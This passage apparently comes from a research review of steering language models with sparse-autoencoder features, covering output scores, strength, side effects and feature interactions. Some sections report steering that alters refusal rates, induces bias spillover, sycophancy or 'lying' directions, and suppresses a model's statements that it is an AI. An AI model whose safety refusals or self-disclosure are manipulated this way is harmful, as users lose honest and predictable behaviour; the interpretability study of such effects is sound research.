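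If a concept left without a feature counts as zero, the filter breaks even at layer 20 when about 54% of the concepts keep a feature, because the average score is 0.546 with the filter and 0.293 without it. At layer 31, the break-even share is 82%. A user with a fixed list of concepts would therefore do better to respond to a low output score by trying another feature, or another method such as prompting, than by giving up on the concept.

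### Later tests of the output score

Liu, Li and colleagues dealt with the missing concepts by comparing methods at every level of *coverage*, the share of concepts kept. They used 500 concepts for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with AxBench's judge and its rule for choosing steering strength. Every method selected from the same set of steered texts, so only the choice of features differed.

Filtering features by output score gave no improvement. The paper's own filter uses a language model to judge, from the agent's descriptions and test scores, whether a feature is suitable for steering. Its area under the score–coverage curve was 30.5% higher than the output score's and 23.2% higher than with no filter, which puts the output score about 6% below no filter. Steering with features that had high output scores often produced text that was no longer fluent or no longer followed the instruction.

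This fits how the score works, since it uses a very high steering strength and doesn't penalize incoherent text. A feature that only works by causing repetition could score as high as the "hair" feature, which steers sensibly at moderate strength.

Liu, Li and colleagues consider their result compatible with the improvement on the 9B model because the model, judge, instructions and strength rule all differed. They also tried Arad and colleagues' strength rule on the 2B model, where it averaged 0.105, compared with 0.140 for AxBench's rule. AxBench's rule has an advantage because it chooses strengths by the same kind of rating that decides the final score. The better-performing filter also takes far more computation because the agent uses about 760,000 language-model tokens per feature.

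Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, got a more favourable result for the output score. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models and tested 100 features from each with AxBench's ratings. They also proposed another measure, the change in *token confidence*. It amplifies the feature after a neutral prompt and records how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changes, in either direction. If $p_{\max}$ is that probability, the measure is

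$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\max}^{\text{steered}} + \log p_{\max}^{\text{unsteered}}$$

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by output score raised the average by 71% to 80%. Selecting them by the change in confidence raised it more, without using a token list. The vocabulary projection may therefore be unnecessary for finding features that steer well. The measure can also pick features like 9508, the "primary" feature that makes the model write "school".

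The size of these gains is uncertain. Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features for each autoencoder, some with only one or two features, and kept the subset that steered best. This inflates the result, because the best of several small subsets will usually look good even if the measure used to choose them is uninformative. They compared it with a subset of the same size chosen by output score, but that size may have suited their own measure better. They also report an average advantage of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply advantages of 13% to 41%.

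In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues tested whether autoencoders with better input-centric descriptions also steer better. For each autoencoder, they measured how well the descriptions predicted which passages activate its features. The rank correlation between this measure and steering performance was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs, the autoencoder with the better descriptions also steered better. This result compares whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show which feature to choose within one.

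### When choosing by activation works

Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that activation can be a good guide to which features to steer if the labels are good. They took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They checked how well the activity of each feature in two autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag matches.

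On several of the site's forums, steering with these features scored close to LoRA on AxBench. One feature matched to "alcohol" made the model translate "good evening" into French correctly and then add a warning to drink responsibly. Leaving out the output score made a modest difference. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so better labels don't fully explain the improvement.

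This seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing features by detection didn't help. But Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for each of 500 given concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best matches. Their tags were also common topics, and prompting worked better on those too. They may have succeeded largely because they could drop difficult concepts, and the same may be true of the output score. They could not get good results with Llama 3.1 8B.

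Their examples also show that the AxBench judge makes mistakes. A feature matched to ornithology led the model to begin a biography of Walt Disney with a "mousey-looking bird" that grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge gave this text a concept rating of zero. Errors like this add noise to every comparison based on the benchmark.

There is stronger evidence that a feature's activity can go with a behaviour without causing it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selects directions with large activation-based coefficients and compares each coefficient with the measured effect of steering. The median coefficient was about 130 to 400 times larger than the steering effect, and the two had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting. The steering steps were small, a quarter of a standard deviation either way, so these figures may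 not hold for strong steering.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) studied methods that steer with many features at once. These methods score each feature by how differently it behaves on examples with and without the target behaviour, then combine the $k$ highest-scoring features into one steering vector. The tasks were changing sentiment, reducing toxicity and resolving conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge.

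Adding more features improved steering at first, but the gains then levelled off or reversed. Another test on Gemma 2 2B combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of the 32 random sets outperformed the ordinary top 100. This is weak evidence by itself, because some random sets will do so by chance if the features in that range are about equally useful, but it does suggest that a feature's exact rank there matters little.

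They attribute this to autoencoders often splitting one concept into several features with similar decoder directions, some of which get low scores because they activate less. Their method therefore adds the nearest neighbours of the highest-ranked features, measured by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and gives closer neighbours more weight. It improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and scoring method, with a median gain of about 1.2 percentage points and a maximum of 4.5.

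This is in effect an output-side criterion. The method adds features with similar decoder directions, which also have similar vocabulary projections and so directly promote similar tokens. Liu, Wang and Zou did not compare it with the output score.

### Predicting the effect without intervening

All the output measures so far require running the steered model. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that numbers from the vocabulary projection alone can predict how well steering works, though for a different kind of direction.

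Billa wrote prompts with a known single-token answer and grouped them into families, each with two possible answers. For each family, the steering direction $\mathbf{d}$ was the difference of means between prompts with the target answer and prompts with the other answer. Adding $\mathbf{d}$ to the prompts with the other answer should make the target answer more likely. If the rest of the model acts approximately like the final normalization and unembedding, the change should follow the target token's value in the vocabulary projection of $\mathbf{d}$. Across three models, that value had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the measured change in the target token's probability.

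The logit lens's accuracy on the model's ordinary activations at an intermediate layer was an even better predictor. Across 24 families and five models, the highest accuracy in any layer had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Accuracy was high for questions about continents, and steering raised the target's probability by up to 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. It was near zero for questions about whether a number is odd or even, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. But across a more varied set of tasks, with different numbers of answers and prompt formats, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

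The result may not apply to autoencoder features. Billa chose the target token in advance, so its projected value could be high or low. A feature's top tokens are by definition the ones with the highest values, so their high rank doesn't predict whether steering will work. A score based only on weights would have to use the size of those values, after putting all the decoder directions on the same scale. Billa also tested only single-token answers, while in AxBench a concept must appear naturally in a long response.

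*Look Before You Steer* also uses only weights, but it considers how closely other decoder directions crowd around a feature's own, rather than tokens. In an example about making a model refuse requests, a feature in a crowded region needed less steering than an isolated one, because pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours.

Arad and colleagues recommend autoencoder features whose listed tokens become likely under steering, which occur mainly in late layers. Billa instead expects features to help most where the model represents a concept in a form that the unembedding can't yet decode, because the difference of means already works where the unembedding can decode the concept. In Gemma 2 2B, that would mean the middle layers, where output scores are low. Testing features from those layers with AxBench's ratings, and with a rule for choosing steering strength that doesn't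 depend on the token list, would show whether they steer poorly or the output score misses their effects.

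## Predicting steering strength and side effects

Someone who has chosen a feature to steer with must still choose a steering strength and check for side effects. This usually means steering at several strengths, reading the output and testing the model on unrelated tasks. A logit profile needs only the weights, so it would save a lot of work if it could predict a suitable strength or the side effects.

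Side effects can be large and hard to guess from the text that activates a feature. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested Claude 3 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions while steering it with 29 features related to social bias and politics. General knowledge scores fell little at steering factors between −5 and 5, but sharply beyond that range. Even within the range, turning up a feature that activates on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

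The researchers had chosen the features by the contexts that activate them, and they concluded that those contexts don't necessarily match the behaviour a feature produces. Some of the spillover may come from the model's own associations. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) reports results from using prompts instead of features. The model gave anti-immigration answers 51% of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion, and 16% when told that it generally supported abortion rights.

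O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* that steering made a model safer but worse at unrelated tasks.

### Side effects and the size of the logit profile

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether a feature's statistics predict the side effects of steering with it, using 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's decoder direction, at a strength of 1, at the last token of each passage in a set of Wikipedia passages, and took two measurements.

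*Stability* is how similar the feature's effect is from one passage to the next. If $\Delta\mathbf{z}_i$ is the change in the logits in passage $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\mathbf{z}}$ is the average change over all $n$ passages, then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(\Delta\mathbf{z}_i,\ \overline{\Delta\mathbf{z}}\big)$$

*Collateral change*, $C$, is the average number of features in a later layer whose activation moves by more than 0.05. A feature with a stronger effect will usually move more of them, so Duan also divides by the average size of the logit change:

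$$\tilde{C} = \frac{C}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \Delta\mathbf{z}_i \rVert}$$

Duan then fitted regressions that predict these measures from groups of statistics. One group describes the logit profile: its length as a vector, its largest entry, and how concentrated it is on a few tokens. Another describes the geometry of the encoder and decoder directions, including *crowding*, the average similarity between a decoder direction and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured values on features not used in the fitting.

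| Model | Collateral change, from logit profile | Collateral change, from geometry | Stability, from logit profile | Stability, from geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.04 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The logit profile predicts collateral change well in Pythia and Llama but not at all in GPT-2 or Gemma. The profile's length is the best single predictor of collateral change in Pythia (correlation 0.39) and Llama (0.46), while crowding is the best in GPT-2 (0.47). In Gemma, the strongest single correlation is between the length of the encoder direction and stability (0.35).

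The Llama result is weaker than it looks because decoder directions in that dictionary differ in length and Duan didn't rescale them, so the same nominal strength pushed some features harder than others. A longer direction has a larger logit profile and moves more features, whatever tokens it promotes. The length of the logit profile correlated at 0.67 with the size of the effect on the logits, but the length of the decoder direction alone correlated at 0.73. When Duan removed the influence of effect size and natural activation from Llama's stability scores, the correlation for the logit profile fell from 0.33 to 0.07.

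This can't explain the Pythia result, because all the decoder directions there have the same length. But Pythia-70M has only six layers, and the features came from the fifth, so the direct path probably accounted for much of their effect.

Duan also used the predictions to select features. From a held-out set, Duan picked the features that a regression predicted would be cleanest and messiest, then steered with both groups on new text. With logit statistics alone, the clean group in Pythia was more stable (0.86 against 0.81, using the absolute value of each cosine), but its collateral change per unit of effect was no lower. In the smaller Llama dictionary, neither difference was statistically significant. In a Llama dictionary four times as large, the clean group was significantly more stable (0.26 against 0.21). With 25 features per group, the Llama results are better read as inconclusive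 than as negative. Adding geometry and *co-activation*, a measure of which features tend to be active together, cut collateral change per unit of effect by about a quarter in the smaller Llama dictionary.

Selecting features this way still requires steering experiments, because the regression is trained on features that have already been used for steering. The useful statistics differ between models, so each new model and dictionary needs its own set of steered features.

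The stability values may matter more to a reader of token lists than the predictions. They were above 0.8 in Pythia and between 0.5 and 0.6 in GPT-2, but only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama, where the features came from the middle of the model. In those two models, the change in any one passage had little in common with the average change, much as Lee and colleagues found for features far from the output.

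All these results come from very weak steering. In GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, the average KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions was at most about 0.007, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test uses 0.25 and 0.5. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the clean features kept their advantage in stability but lost it in collateral change. "Collateral" is also a misleading term, because the count includes every later feature that changes, even those that carry the intended effect. The feature that makes Gemma write "school" after "primary", for example, can only work by changing what later layers compute.

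### How hard a feature must be pushed

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the strength needed to make a model refuse more requests. If $B(\alpha, f)$ is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses when steered with feature $f$ at strength $\alpha$, the required strength is

$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

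They tried eight positive strengths from 0.25 to 20. They started with the 300 features in each dictionary that were active much more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then dropped any that barely changed the model's next-token probabilities when clamped. This filter left 75 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B but removed none in Llama.

Among the remaining features, those with close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need less steering strength. For features that reached the threshold, the table gives the rank correlation between the required strength and the feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest decoder directions.

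| Model | Layer | Features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 88 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 73 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 | 54 | −0.13, not significant |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 73 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 54 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 300 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 300 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18 | 98 | about 0 |

These correlations can help rank features but not set a strength. A regression on the geometry explained almost none of the variation in the size of $\alpha^*$. This is partly because of the grid of strengths, since 87 of the 88 features in the first row needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5. Even so, in a larger dictionary for the same layer, geometry ranked the features better than a trial run at strength 1 (−0.44 against −0.34).

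Khan and colleagues suggest that steering with a crowded feature also pushes in the directions of its neighbours, which add to the effect if they too concern refusal. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times more aligned with the average direction of the selected features. But the later layers receive only the steered vector, so having neighbours in the dictionary can't strengthen the push. More likely, autoencoders place many features in regions that the model uses heavily, and later layers respond strongly to those regions. A comparison of the two dictionaries supports this. The average strength required was 3.39 in both, even though the average similarity to the closest neighbour was 0.55 in the larger one and 0.39 in the smaller one.

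The measure of refusal is also weak. A program looked for phrases such as "I cannot". In a check on 160 responses, it found only 57.5% of the refusals, although 97.9% of the responses it flagged were refusals. It missed responses that declined without a stock phrase, for instance by objecting that a request perpetuates a stereotype. Khan and colleagues argue that these errors hide part of the true correlation, which is right if the errors are unrelated to geometry. If crowded features tend to produce stock phrases and isolated ones produce softer refusals, the errors would exaggerate the correlation.

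Khan and colleagues didn't test whether the logit profile predicts steering strength. For a feature near the output and a single target token, the profile gives an estimate, found by solving the odds formula for the activation that makes the token likely. Refusal has no single target token, and for features in the middle layers, computation in later layers would make the estimate unreliable.

### How the effect changes with strength

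The vocabulary projection gives one ranking of tokens for all positive strengths. The probabilities behave less simply. If each token's logit weight $w_t$ is fixed, its probability $p_t$ changes with the strength $\alpha$ at the rate

$$\frac{dp_t}{d\alpha} = p_t\Big(w_t - \sum_s p_s w_s\Big)$$

A token gains probability only while its weight is above the model's current average. Steering moves probability to the tokens with the highest weights, which raises that average, so more and more tokens fall below it and start to lose probability. In the earlier example, "coffee" gains probability up to a strength of about 1.5, where it reaches 29%, and then loses it to "tea".

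Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that most tokens follow this rise and fall in a simplified model, and observed the same pattern in real ones. They tested eleven language models, steering with differences of means rather than autoencoder features. Lower entries in a token list may therefore matter at moderate strengths even if only the top few matter at high ones.

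Their simplified model also connects the logit profile to side effects. For small strengths, steering increases the model's prediction error on ordinary text by about

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{t \sim p}(w_t)\big]$$

The variance is over the tokens to which the model assigns high probability in a given context, and the average is over contexts. Under the formula, doubling the strength quadruples the damage, and a direction whose weights vary more among likely tokens does more damage at the same strength. This is a reason to expect some link between the size of a profile and side effects, at least near the output. The formula leaves out indirect effects because the simplified model has no later layers.

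At very high strength, the logits approach the vocabulary projection. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this holds even when many layers follow the feature, because each layer normalizes its input and the layer's output stays bounded while the added vector keeps growing. But at that strength the model's output no longer depends on the prompt, so it is useless.

At very low strength, the total effect is close to linear, so a derivative-based method such as Query Lens should describe it well. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compared a derivative-based prediction with the measured change in the log-probability of a known answer. For small steps, the two matched almost exactly. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the prediction nearly always had the right sign. At five times that size, it was off by more than half for most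 features.

Useful steering strengths often fall between these extremes, where neither kind of list is guaranteed to be accurate. The "primary" feature would be a good test of the limit. If the limit applies, steering much more strongly with this feature should eventually make the model repeat "primary" instead of "school".

### One feature, several behaviours

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a case in which increasing the steering strength changed more than individual tokens. One feature of Qwen3 1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", based on the text that most activates it. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its nature contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that it is a language model. Amplifying the feature to a strength of 500 lowered the rate to 34.4%, the opposite of what the label suggests,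 and the model began to write in a contemplative voice about pondering the nature of thought. At 1,000, the disclaimers were gone and the text looped.

Most of the contemplative text was poor. Only 12 of the 96 answers at strength 500 passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, although the usual detector of repetitive text flagged none. A comparable feature in Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence. Subtracting its direction at strength 200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share written as "we" from 6% to 100%. The text remained about as varied as before.

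Nobody knows how common such features are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other convincing cases, but Qwen's text had usually degenerated by the time its style changed, so the screen could have missed some.

An output-centric description might have predicted the new voice better than the original labels did. If words about contemplation are at the top of the Qwen feature's logit profile, or "we" is at the bottom of the Gemma feature's, the profile would have pointed to that voice. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues' prompt mixes promoted and suppressed tokens, so the resulting description wouldn't show which sign of steering produces which voice. And a description based on the contemplative text would leave out the disclaimers that accompany the feature at its ordinary strength. TokenChange has a similar limitation because it measures the effect at one clamp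 value.

The effect of steering a feature can also depend on which other features are steered at the same time. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three sometimes kept the format of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 texts. It found none in 360 texts from five other sets of three features, although those sets damaged the text in other ways.

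The three directions together make a push almost twice as long as one alone, so size could explain part of the damage. With the push matched for size, suppressing the philosophy feature alone produced the codes in 1 of 90 texts, and random directions produced them in 6 of 2,400. The comparison with the single feature is inconclusive because the confidence intervals overlap slightly. In Llama, suppressing a single feature at matched size did about as much damage as suppressing three.

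The vocabulary projection can't represent interactions between features. Apart from normalization, the profile of a sum of feature directions is the sum of their profiles, so the separate profiles already contain everything the projection can predict about the combination. Any further effect of combining features must come from the later layers or the final normalization.

### From tokens to tone and refusal

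A token list can suggest a tone if the tone has its own vocabulary. Taimeskhanov and colleagues collected the words that became most likely when they steered very strongly toward various traits. The words for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for sycophancy included "brilliant", "admiring" and "impeccable". Most readers could guess either trait from these words. For lying, the words were "absurd", "ridiculous", "thieves", "truth" and "spiritual", which few people would connect with dishonesty. These are selected examples from several models, and the steering vectors came from text written to display each trait, so autoencoder features may give less recognizable lists.

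Refusal can only partly be detected from tokens. The phrase detector in Khan and colleagues' experiment checked complete responses and still missed many refusals, and a list of next-token candidates contains less information than a complete response. The list might reveal a feature that promotes "cannot" or "unable", but it would probably miss one that makes the model object to a request without using stock phrases.

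Token lists are least informative about opinions and biases. In Anthropic's experiments, steering the anti-abortion feature changed the model's answers to immigration questions. The words or answer letter that express an anti-immigration view differ from question to question, so a fixed set of promoted tokens can't account for the change. Finding this effect required asking the steered model about immigration, which neither the feature's label nor its activating text would have suggested.
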